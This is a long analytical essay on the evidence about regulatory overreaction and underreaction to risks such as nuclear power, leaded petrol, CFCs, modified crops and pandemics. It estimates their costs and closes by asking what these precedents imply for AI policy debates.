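Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who doubt that global warming is dangerous, produced a list with the opposite slant to the European Environment Agency's. For *The Global Warming Alarm*, they asked experts and searched the literature for earlier alarms that resembled the one about climate. They received 71 suggestions and kept the 26 that predicted a catastrophe caused by human effects on the environment, had the support of experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. They judged all 26 forecasts wrong. Governments had acted in 23 cases, and Green and Armstrong thought the action did harm in 20.

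The statistician Gelman (2013) found their general approach appealing but its execution "disturbingly flawed". A list of 26 warnings with no accurate ones is suspicious in itself. The warning about CFCs seems to meet all their conditions and was correct, so the list must have left out or misjudged at least one accurate warning.

| Study | Where the cases came from | Cases | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
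| Hansen and Tickner | Precautions that somebody had called needless | 88 | 4 |
| Mazur | Publicised American controversies, 1948–1971 | 31 | 13 |
| *The Global Warming Alarm* | Alarms thought to resemble the one about global warming | 26 | 26 |

### Is Europe more cautious than the United States?

The best sampling comes from *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005), which compares how strictly the two regulate rather than how often each makes errors. Earlier comparisons mostly used a few famous cases. Hammitt and colleagues instead gathered hundreds of lists of risks, mainly from academic studies, merged duplicates to get 2,878 separate risks, and drew 100 at random.

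For each of these risks, two researchers independently looked up the rules in force in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equally strict or the difference was unclear. The researchers then agreed on a joint score and gave it less weight where information was poor. The average over all risks and years was 0.04 weighted and −0.02 unweighted, and neither differed significantly from zero.

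The researchers did find a slight shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990, no larger than if 3–6% of the risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 of the 100 risks and the United States on 14. The most common pattern, with 33 risks, was no difference in any year, but 12 of these were counted that way only because the researchers had found no information about the rules.

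The political scientist David Vogel disagreed, arguing in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that Europe had overtaken the United States in strictness around 1990, in cases such as genetically modified food and hormones in beef. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that he had generalised from the most visible cases. The United States had been stricter about smoking, fine particles in the air and the danger of spreading mad cow disease through blood donations. The stricter rules had shifted from the United States to Europe for only 5% of the risks in their sample.

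Vogel answered that he was interested in important risks caused by business, and that counting gives trivial and important risks equal weight. Counting only business risks makes little difference, because about 80 of the 100 risks involved business and only five of those showed the reversal. His second point is a fair criticism of any count. Wiener and colleagues reply that tobacco and fine particles are among the deadliest risks and do not fit his account, though they concede that climate change does.

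This is good evidence against treating Europe's rules on modified crops as typical of European regulation, but it is almost no help in measuring how often regulators overreact or underreact. Two governments with identical rules could both be far too strict or far too lax. Hammitt and colleagues did not record when scientists first warned of each risk or whether the danger turned out to be real. They also scored the rules as written, without checking enforcement.

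### What the counts miss

An error rate requires a count of the correct decisions as well as the mistakes, and historians mostly write about the mistakes.

Successful regulations are hard to find because they attract little attention. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required bacon producers to use less nitrite, which can form cancer-causing compounds, and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks their formation. Within a year nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of those compounds, and nitrite still protected people from botulism. Hansen and Tickner's survey includes the case only because critics had called it one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. Warnings that officials rightly ignored are even harder to find, and nobody can list the technologies that investors abandoned because they expected trouble with regulators.

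An invented example shows how misleading the recorded cases can be. Suppose that scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 300 are true.

| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators restrict | 200 | 200 |
| Regulators do nothing | 100 | 500 |

Half of the 400 restrictions are needless. Needless restrictions are also twice as common as missed dangers, 200 against 100. But a historian decades later sees only what the evidence has settled, which might look like this:

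| What became of the errors | Needless restrictions | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Proved to be an error | 10 | 80 |
| Evidence never settled | 120 | 20 |
| Some other, smaller risk turned up | 50 | – |
| Nobody ever disputed the decision | 20 | – |
| **Total** | **200** | **100** |

The historian counts 10 false positives and 80 false negatives, and concludes that delay is eight times as common as needless caution, when it is actually half as common. The count is skewed because people keep using the dangerous products that regulators missed, so injuries accumulate and somebody eventually studies them. Once a product is banned, nobody is exposed to it, and there may be little money for research that could show it was safe. Suppose also that the rules were much stricter than necessary in 60 of the 200 cases of real danger. None of those would appear among the false positives.

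The numbers in this example are invented, and different ones would give different results. A missed danger can also stay hidden if it slightly raises the rate of a common cancer or lowers every child's IQ by a few points. Makers of a restricted product sometimes do pay for studies to clear it. The example shows only that hundreds of restrictions could be needless even if just a handful have been proven to be false positives, so the survey of 88 cases cannot rule that out.

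"Error rate" can also mean different things. In the example, 50% of restrictions are needless, but regulators restrict only 29% of the harmless things they are warned about, and they miss 33% of the real dangers. A company facing a new rule may care most about the first figure, and someone designing a regulatory agency needs the other two. People who argue about which error is more common rarely say which figure they mean.

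### Data that would settle it

A better study would start with early warnings and trace what happened after each one. Researchers would collect warnings from some past decade, using scientific journals, petitions to agencies and company filings, and would include those that nobody took up. They would then draw a random sample and record the date of each warning, how likely experts at the time thought the harm was, and what several governments did.

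A separate panel, not told what the regulators had done, would then judge how dangerous the product had been, using at least 30 years of later evidence. It would give a probability rather than a verdict, so a case with a 60% chance of being harmless would count as 0.6 of a harmless case instead of being set aside as unresolved. The panel would apply the same standard of proof to harm and to safety. Other researchers would compare each rule with the mildest one that would have controlled the danger, so that the study could include disputes like the one over nuclear power.

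Wiener and colleagues have offered their list of risks and their random sample to other researchers, and were also studying a smaller sample of 30 in more depth. Their list lacks the dates of the first warnings and any judgement of how real the dangers were. Adding these for the 100 sampled risks would be manageable, since drawing up the list and scoring the sample took a small team about two years. If 20% of a sample of 100 rules turned out to be needless, the true figure would be roughly 12–28%, which is imprecise but much better than anything available now.

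Researchers would need a second list, made from patents, licence applications and cancelled projects, to cover technologies that never reached the market. Even that list would miss ideas that investors dropped before anyone filed papers. Where governments made different decisions about the same product, as India and Bangladesh did with Bt aubergine, researchers can at least see what one country gave up by looking at the other.

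## How large the losses are and how long they last

A count of errors gives a needless warning on a sweetener the same weight as fifty years of lead in petrol, so the size and length of each error matter too. No study seems to compare the five cases in a common unit, so the estimates below come from separate research. The last two columns are rough judgements from the evidence on each case.

| Case | Best estimate (range) | Compared with | Share due to the error | Confidence |
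|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, worldwide since 1986 | 318 million life-years (55–580 million) | Reactor fleets growing at their earlier pace | A quarter to a half | Very low |
| Golden Rice, India, one decade | 1.4 million life-years | Rice on sale from the early 2000s | Well under half | Low |
| All modified crops, 2019 | $69 billion of farm output | No bans on growing them | Perhaps half | Low |
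| Leaded petrol, United States | 400 million IQ points (200–600 million) | Lead-free petrol throughout | More than half | High that the loss is large, moderate on its size |
| Ozone depletion | About 100 American deaths a year, plus warming equal to 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Half as much CFC production in 1974–1987 | Nearly all | Low |
| COVID-19, worldwide, 2020–2021 | 14.9 million deaths (13.3–16.6 million) | No pandemic | Unknown | High on the total, very low on the share |
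| English lockdown, March 2020 | 23,000 deaths (10,000–33,000) | The same measures a week earlier | Nearly all | Moderate |

The figures in the second column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The nuclear and COVID-19 rows compare what happened with an outcome no regulator could have delivered, while the ozone and lockdown rows count only the harm from acting late.

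The estimate that bans prevent $69 billion of output comes from Hansen and Wingender (2022), *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*. They estimate that the genetically modified crops farmers already grow added $39 billion to world output in the same year. Much of the missing output would come from poor, warm countries. Extrapolating from other countries, they calculate that maize yields in India, for instance, could rise by as much as 64%. The loss is smaller than the missing output, because extra output lowers prices for other farmers and takes work to harvest. ISAAA's *Evaluation of Economic and Environmental Impacts of a Global GMO Ban* (2016) describes a Purdue University model in which banning the existing crops would cost the world up to $9.75 billion, about a quarter of the $39 billion they add to output. If the same ratio holds for the crops that bans prevented,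 the actual loss is about $17 billion a year.

### How much of the nuclear loss belongs to regulation

Makarin and colleagues estimate a drop of 0.3 nuclear reactors a year per country, with a standard error of 0.127, which is consistent with about 70 to 710 missing reactors. That range reflects only statistical error, and there is more uncertainty about why the reactors are missing.

Many American reactor projects were in trouble before Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or half-built reactors and cancelled nine, which Hansen and Tickner attribute only partly to public opposition. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists the licensing requirements that followed the accidents among many reasons for rising costs. China builds reactors far more cheaply, but *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and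 colleagues, 2025) recommends strengthening regulation along with domestic supply chains, so China's example does not clearly support looser rules. Attributing a quarter to a half of the missing reactors to regulation is therefore reasonable, but it is still a guess.

The death rate from coal provides a check on the total. If the shortfall grew evenly over 38 years, each missing reactor was missing for an average of 19 years, for a total of about 7,400 reactor-years. At 8 terawatt-hours per reactor per year and 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal power, burning coal instead killed about 1.5 million people. If each lost ten years of life, the loss is about 15 million life-years, a twentieth of the published figure.

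| Share of missing reactors blamed on regulation | Reactors | Life-years, published method | Life-years, from coal's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 389 | 318 million | 15 million |
| Half | 195 | 159 million | 7 million |
| A quarter | 97 | 79 million | 4 million |

Part of the gap arises because the published method uses a life-expectancy index that measures the gain from breathing cleaner air for a lifetime, not for 19 years. The method also credits each reactor with the benefit of a whole plant. The lower figures may be too low, because they use a European death rate for coal, and the rate would be higher in crowded Asian cities. But most of the missing reactors were in rich democracies, and some of the replacement was gas, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth.

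More reactors would have meant more accidents, but these would cancel only about 2% of the 15 million life-years. The world has had one Chernobyl in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, another 7,400 reactor-years would have brought about a third of another such accident, or a loss of 0.3 million life-years on the high estimate of 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl.

### Putting a price on deaths and IQ points

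Comparing a lost IQ point with a death from coal smoke takes several conversions, and each of them hides something.

The first adjustment is to count life-years instead of deaths. A child who dies of vitamin A deficiency may lose 65 years of life, while the average person who died of COVID-19 lost perhaps 10 to 16. Counting life-years therefore gives more weight to Golden Rice and less to the pandemic. Many people object to treating an old person's death as a smaller loss. In 2003 the EPA dropped a method that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less, after pensioners' groups protested against what they called a "senior death discount".

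Economists put a dollar value on deaths by observing how much extra pay people accept for taking risks. If workers want $1,000 a year more for a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. American agencies value a life at roughly that amount. Spread over 40 remaining years, it comes to $250,000 per life-year. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that workers often don't know the risks of a job, or have no safer one to choose, so their wages don't show what they think their lives are worth.

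The method also gives lower values in poorer countries, because people with less money accept smaller payments for taking a risk. In 1995, economists writing for the United Nations climate panel valued a death in a rich country at about 15 times as much as a death in a poor country, and several governments objected. Valuing deaths this way would make the estimated loss from not having Golden Rice very small. The totals below use the American value everywhere, which is fairer to Indian children but does not reflect what India could spend.

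Using figures from Grosse and colleagues, each IQ point lost reduces a person's earnings by 1.76% of $723,000, or about $12,700. The 200 million to 600 million points that Americans lost to leaded petrol would then be worth $2.5 trillion to $7.6 trillion. This leaves out adult deaths and any harm from lower IQ other than lost pay. However, some of the extra pay of people with higher IQs comes from beating others to good jobs, so if everybody gained 5 points, the total gain might be smaller than this calculation suggests.

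### Discounting

Economists also give less weight to later losses. A loss of $1 million in t years counts today as:

$1 million ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

where r is the yearly discount rate. American agencies have long used 3% and 7%. At 3%, a loss of $1 million in 50 years counts as $228,000, and at 7% as only $34,000.

The usual defence of discounting is that money grows. A government that invests $228,000 at 3% will have $1 million in 50 years to spend on the victims. This defence is weak when money cannot repair the harm, such as brain damage from lead. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that caring less about people's enjoyments merely because they come later is "ethically indefensible". But without any discounting, a tiny harm that lasts forever outweighs everything else, so few economists reject discounting entirely.

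The next table gives the value of each loss as it would have looked at the time of the decision. It attributes a quarter to a half of the nuclear shortfall and at least half the damage from leaded petrol to regulation. For COVID-19, it assumes, only as an illustration, that better preparation would have prevented a tenth of the harm.

| Loss, in trillions of dollars | Undiscounted | Years from decision to harm | At 3% | At 7% |
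|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 0.9–40 | 20 | 0.5–22 | 0.2–10 |
| COVID-19 | 5.1 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1.3–7.6 | 40 | 0.4–2.3 | 0.1–0.5 |
| CFCs made through delay | – | – | 1.8 | under 0.5 |
| Golden Rice, India | under 0.2 | 5 | under 0.2 | under 0.2 |

Without discounting, the losses from leaded petrol and COVID-19 are about equal. At a discount rate of 7%, the loss from COVID-19 is about eight times the highest figure for lead, simply because the pandemic came soon after the warnings. An official in 1926 who discounted at that rate would have had little reason to worry about children born in the 1960s.

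The CFC figures cover only warming, and they already include discounting. In 2021 the American government put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $51 with a 3% discount rate and $14 with a 5% rate. For 35 billion tonnes, the damage comes to $1.8 trillion at 3% and $0.5 trillion at 5%. Both totals are probably too high, because the lost ozone offset some of the warming. EPA's 2023 revision, which used a 2% rate and newer climate research, put the damage at $190 a tonne, which would raise the total to $6.7 trillion.

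The range for nuclear power is so wide that it could rank first or nearly last, so nobody can tell from these totals whether overreaction or underreaction has caused larger losses. Golden Rice has the smallest loss in the table at either rate, and the loss from leaded petrol is the best established of the large ones.

### How long each error lasted

The first warning is easier to date for underreaction than for overreaction. For overreaction, the table uses the date of the first good sign that a rule was too strict. For nuclear power, that sign was rising costs, which did not prove the rules were excessive.

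| Error | First credible warning | Binding action or reversal | Time between | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination (over) | Summer 1976 | Suspended December 1976 | About 5 months | Never for some patients |
| European halt to crop approvals (over) | 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004 | 6 years | Europe still grows almost none |
| India's aubergine moratorium (over) | 2010 | None | 16 years so far | No date |
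| American nuclear rules (over) | Late 1970s | Revision proposed in 2026 | Nearly 50 years | 2040s at the earliest |
| English lockdown (under) | Early March 2020 | 23 March 2020 | Under 3 weeks | Never for the dead |
| CFCs (under) | 1974 | Treaty of 1987 | 13 years | About 2066 over Antarctica |
| Pandemic preparedness (under) | 2016 | Agreement adopted in 2025, not in force | 10 years so far | No date |
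| Leaded petrol, United States (under) | 1925 | First limits in 1973, road ban in 1996 | 48–71 years | After 2070, when the last exposed children have died |

Neither overreaction nor underreaction was reliably corrected sooner. The speed of correction depended more on how quickly the harm became visible and whether one body could act on it. The officials who ran the 1976 vaccination campaign had set up a system to watch for side effects, and it detected the nerve disorder within weeks. Sencer and Millar, two insiders, call the system the programme's "Trojan horse" in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Lead harmed children slowly and invisibly, and the American government acted mainly after a law on smog had forced carmakers to change their engines. The ozone treaty's members had agreed in advance to review the science, which let them tighten the limits within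 three years.

Mistaken caution about genetically modified crops has lasted especially long. Hansen and Wingender observe that few countries change their policy on these crops once it is set, and that the first decision could depend on procedure. Bolivia and Colombia let companies run field trials while officials assessed the risks, and approved crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peru required these steps in sequence, and by the time companies were ready, the opposition was too strong. Mexico did change its policy, but to a more restrictive one, when it withdrew its 2012 permission for modified soybeans after honey producers worried about their exports to Europe.

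### What nobody can repair

The estimate in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) separates harms that later treatment can cure or reduce, such as diarrhoea, from those it cannot, such as death, blindness, stunted growth and cognitive damage. Answering critics in 2016, Wesseler and Zilberman maintained that regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life-years. The distinction is useful in the other cases too. For example, removing lead from petrol protected later children but did not undo the harm to those who had already breathed it.

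An industry's lost skills are a different kind of loss, because money and time can restore them. Many of the people who built the earlier American reactors retired before utilities tried again. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the cost of the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia at about $15,700 per kilowatt. The government estimates that another large reactor would cost $7,821 per kilowatt before interest. Part of the gap is interest, and part is the cost of relearning how to build reactors. Politicians now want to pay that cost. The Hoover Institution notes that twenty countries pledged in 2023 to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

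Accidents also cause long-lasting losses. Makarin and colleagues report that in 1991 Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on the consequences of Chernobyl, and in 2002 it still spent 6%. Post-Chernobyl restrictions on some British sheep farms lasted until 2012.

### The chance that justifies a precaution

All these totals are hindsight. An official who decides beforehand needs the break-even probability, which for a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss H is:

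C ÷ H

The 1976 swine flu vaccine was expected to cost $135 million. The United States had lost $7 billion in the 1957 pandemic and $3.9 billion in the milder one of 1968. Dividing the vaccine's cost by these losses gives a break-even probability of 1.9% for a repeat of 1957 and 3.5% for a repeat of 1968. If the losses are in the prices of their own time, adjusting them for inflation would lower both probabilities.

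But this assumes that the vaccine prevents the whole loss and harms nobody. If it prevents only a share e of the loss, and its side effects cost S whether or not the epidemic comes, the threshold becomes:

(C + S) ÷ (e × H)

Suppose the vaccine protects 70% of the people who receive it. If 60% of Americans are vaccinated, it prevents 42% of the loss. Only about a fifth were actually vaccinated before the campaign stopped, which would have prevented 14% of the loss. Compensation and legal costs came to about $100 million, which can serve as an estimate of the harm from side effects.

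| Assumption, for a repeat of 1957 | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine prevents everything | $135 million | $7 billion | 1.9% |
| 60% vaccinated, 70% of them protected | $135 million | $2.9 billion | 4.6% |
| 20% vaccinated, 70% of them protected | $135 million | $1 billion | 14% |
| The same, with side effects | $235 million | $1 billion | 24% |

For a repeat of 1968, the last figure would be 43%. A stockpile would also have prevented part of the loss, so the benefit of vaccinating everyone at once is only the additional loss it would have prevented.

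Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published a more careful version of this calculation on 30 September, the day before vaccination began. They asked flu experts for estimates and used a 10% chance of an epidemic, which they thought could cost over $6 billion. At $1 per person for buying and giving the vaccine, offering it to everyone did not bring the largest net benefit. Offering it only to people aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59% accepted. *From jurisdiction to veridiction*, a history of such studies, notes that earlier ones had mostly defended decisions already made, whereas this one set out what would have to be true for the decision to be right.

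Sencer and Millar object that children spread flu, so a plan that left out everyone under 25 could have failed. That is a serious flaw in counting only the people who receive the vaccine. But the 10% estimate is above the 4.6% threshold and well below 24%, so the case for the programme depended on far more people accepting the vaccine than did.

The threshold also depends on the value placed on a life. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so a cost of $7 billion implies at most $100,000 per death. At today's value of $10 million each, those deaths alone come to $700 billion, while the vaccine would cost about $800 million in today's money. The simple threshold then falls to about 0.1%. It rises to only about 1% if a fifth of people are vaccinated and 22 die of side effects, so on modern values a 10% chance of a pandemic would have justified the campaign.

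The estimate of 22 deaths is based on 10 extra cases of the nerve disorder per million vaccinations, the rate in the review *Vaccine Hesitancy*, and on the death rate among the first reported cases. Another review, *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, gives 4.9 to 5.9 cases per million, which would roughly halve the number of deaths.

Sencer and Millar conclude that officials should prefer doing too much to doing too little if people could die. They call the risk of unnecessary spending minimal, but money was not the only loss. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes a lasting effect on people's willingness to be vaccinated and a loss of confidence in officials. Nobody has measured how many deaths followed. If lost trust led to 100 more deaths from other diseases, that would add $1 billion to the losses, more than the vaccine cost.

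By the same arithmetic, preparing to make vaccines quickly is well worth the money. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that having enough doses at the start of an average flu pandemic would be worth about $730 billion to Americans, and that the benefit would shrink with each week of delay. Capacity costing $1 billion a year would therefore be worth having if the yearly chance of such a pandemic exceeded 0.14%. There were three flu pandemics in the twentieth century, which suggests a yearly chance of about 3%.

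## Whether the cases carry over to AI

People on every side of the argument over AI cite nuclear power. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, used it to warn people who wanted to shut down systems like ChatGPT. He recalled that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt "absolutely sure" they were right. In his view, they made reactors so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause climate change. He took this to show that people can be completely wrong about a frightening technology without feeling any doubt. He did not conclude that AI is safe, but he distrusts detailed forecasts about it, whether they predict utopia or disaster.

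Aaronson overstates what the activists achieved, since high interest rates and weak demand were already stopping American reactor orders in 1974. One of his readers added that most activists of the time must have expected oil to run out soon, so they could hardly have foreseen that people would keep burning it for decades. The warning about certainty still holds, but it applies equally to people who are certain that AI is harmless.

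On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted Aaronson's history and added another example of harmful caution, the planning reviews that make housing scarce. He also counted petrol, refrigerants and medicines as good bets overall, although some of them did great harm. But he thought AI was different because it might destroy the world, and he considered it unwise to risk everything even on a good bet.

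### Never staking everything

Alexander took this from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to risk in a series of favourable bets. If a bet pays even money, the right share to risk equals the gambler's edge, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Putanumonit's *kelly bet on everything* (2020) gives the example of a bet with a 55% chance of winning, where the edge is 10% and the gambler should therefore risk 10% of the money available.

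Suppose the chance of winning is 60%, which makes the edge 20%, and a gambler with $1,000 makes ten such bets.

| Share staked each time | Average result | Result after six wins and four losses | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,480 | $1,223 | 0% |
| 50% | $2,594 | $712 | 0% |
| 100% | $6,192 | $0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything gives the highest average, but only because of a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and ending up with $1,024,000. Six wins and four losses is the most likely outcome, and then the 20% stake does best. If p is the chance of winning and f is the share staked, money grows in the long run at a rate of:

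p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1, which is the edge. When f is 1, the second term is minus infinity, because a gambler who has lost everything cannot play again.

Several of Alexander's readers objected that the rule assumes a particular utility function, which describes how much each extra dollar is worth to the gambler. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* makes the same objection. The Kelly stake maximizes expected utility only if every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000. For someone who values every dollar equally, the best strategy is to stake everything each time. A commenter in *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* accepts this but points out that Kelly betting still makes money grow fastest in the long run, whatever the gambler's utility function.

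*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes an extreme case from an interview between the economist Tyler Cowen and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing this one, and Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds, the average number of Earths would be 1.22, but the chance that any were left would be about 0.1%.

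The objection is mathematically correct, but few people would accept Bankman-Fried's bet, so it does little to support staking everything. The Kelly criterion has a worse problem. Its logarithmic utility makes losing everything infinitely bad, so no reward could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Taleb's argument about ruin has the same problem. Aaronson, for one, wrote that he might accept a chance of catastrophe as high as 2% if humanity could learn the answers to all its greatest questions. With 8 billion people alive, 2% is 160 million deaths on average, which many people would consider far too many. The Kelly criterion cannot settle that disagreement, which is about how probable the catastrophe is and what the benefits are worth.

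Other readers of Astral Codex Ten disputed the comparison. One argued that giving up AI would also be a bet of 100%, since it would forfeit all the benefits. But a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible. Another pointed out that AI research consists of many separate projects, so a Kelly gambler would raise the stakes after each success and lower them after each failure. This is a good argument for releasing AI systems in stages, as long as no single stage could be fatal. A third observed that a gambler can leave the casino, but a country that stops its own research cannot stop anyone else's.

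### Doing without a technology

Alexander doesn't think stopping AI would be safe either. AI Impacts quotes him putting the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he also thought a world without AI was more than 50% likely to end up dead or in steep decline within a century. If both choices could end in ruin, a rule against staking everything is no help in choosing between them. Alexander concluded that short, carefully designed pauses might help.

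AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thinks he is too pessimistic about a world without AI, citing nuclear power as a precedent. In 1973 the American government expected reactors to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Other industries kept growing, though someone who had known about the shortfall in advance might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. AI Impacts also cites research on cooling the planet artificially, vaccine challenge trials and the genetic modification of people. Ordinary laws and scientific norms have held all of these back, without the global police state that some opponents of an AI pause fear.

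This is good evidence that a society can do without a promising technology, but weaker evidence that doing so causes little harm. AI Impacts describes the decades since 1978 as hardly catastrophic, but even on the lower estimates, regulation of nuclear power led to the loss of millions of life-years. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, so that evidence is of little use for judging a permanent ban.

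### Risks dismissed as speculative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of treating AI as an ordinary technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk. They don't think policymakers should base restrictions on estimates of its probability, because there are no similar past events to base those estimates on.

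The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to surpass people within about two to ten years, replied later in 2025 with the example of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, Tyler Cowen described two groups arguing about the new virus. The "growthers" saw cases multiplying and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most things change slowly. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are repeating the base-raters' mistake of treating uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety.

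It also denies that speculative risks are a separate category. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nuclear war is not a speculative risk, but forecasters disagree widely about how likely it is too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter above 40%.

COVID-19 is a convenient example, since people who dismiss alarms based on base rates are often right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, citing the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It replies that people don't have to believe every alarm, but should use expert judgement, cost-benefit analysis and common sense, and should not assume that a danger is absent because it is uncertain. That is a sound reply to anyone who would ignore AI risk until there is proof, but it does not show that AI resembles the virus more than the comet. By March 2020 the virus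 had killed thousands of people, and doctors knew how earlier coronaviruses had spread. Researchers can measure how quickly AI is improving, but they have no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control and causing a catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project also uses nuclear power as an example of starting too late. It regrets that countries did not start building many reactors decades ago, because building enough now to limit climate change could take decades. So it agrees with Aaronson that opposing nuclear power was a mistake, but concludes that people should prepare for AI early. The example supports preparation better than it supports restriction, since preparing would have meant building more reactors.

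Narayanan and Kapoor also expect most AI accidents, like reactor accidents, to do their damage close to where the system is in use, so a country that neglects safety will mainly hurt itself. There was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power, where accidents led to a public backlash. They acknowledge that their comparison leaves out military AI. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap, because armed forces buy AI from the same companies as everyone else.

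### Encryption and the case for resilience

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Derek Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects had so far looked normal, with American unemployment still under 5%. But he suggests that AI that improves itself may differ from earlier technologies such as cars, which changed the world but did not "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

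Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They understood Thompson to be defending extraordinary government action, and they set out three features that make a measure more extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
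- It bypasses the normal process of making laws, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Their main historical example is the US government's attempt to control encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

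Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the harm done by the export controls on encryption. American software companies lost business to foreign rivals, while determined users obtained strong encryption anyway. Manufacturers also deliberately weakened the encryption in their products so that they could export them. As late as 2023, researchers were finding security holes linked to this practice in a radio system that emergency services use. But Vermeer thinks the controls very probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, so they did not fail completely.

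Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, as Wildavsky recommended. When computer worms began spreading across the internet, companies wrote safer software, tested it automatically and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the testing tools were far better than any person at finding flaws. Attackers could download them too, but defenders gained more from them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a while and that government action might have reduced the harm. For AI they recommend similar work in hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

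This fits the pandemic evidence, where vaccine research and testing capacity were the best investments. But it works only if defenders can rely on their tools. The AI Futures Project objects that there is no defence if attackers and defenders both use AI systems that have their own hostile goals.

The two camps have since moved somewhat closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and want to measure how close it is to automating AI research. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat with better models, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect slow-moving organisations to limit the pace of change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They also worry about too much caution, such as resistance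 to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

### Comparing the features that matter

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none was a perfect match. He thinks the best precedent depends on how AI develops. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment governments can track, international controls like those on nuclear technology might suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to build, the closest precedent is genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on a voluntary moratorium in the 1970s and resumed work under safety rules.

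The same approach works for the five cases in this debate. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Worst plausible loss | Time from warning to serious harm | Substitutes | Evidence before most of the damage? | Can governments enforce limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regional | Unpredictable | Coal at first, now also wind and solar | Yes | Yes |
| Modified crops | Disputed, probably limited | Years, for resistant weeds | Ordinary seed | Yes | Mostly |
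| Leaded petrol | Very large but limited | Decades | Yes, at some cost | Yes, but few people looked for it | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | Global | About a decade | Yes, often cheap | Partly | Yes, with few producers |
| Pandemics | Global | Weeks | – | Only if officials act within days | Briefly |
| AI | Disputed, possibly extinction | Disputed, months to decades | For some uses | Some already | Partly |

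AI matches none of the other rows, and two of its entries are the very things people disagree about.

### How bad the worst case could be

If the worst AI accident would be about as bad as Chernobyl, governments can compare costs and benefits in the ordinary way, and the losses from excessive caution about nuclear power are a strong warning against excessive caution about AI. If AI could kill everyone, Alexander's objection to staking everything is much stronger.

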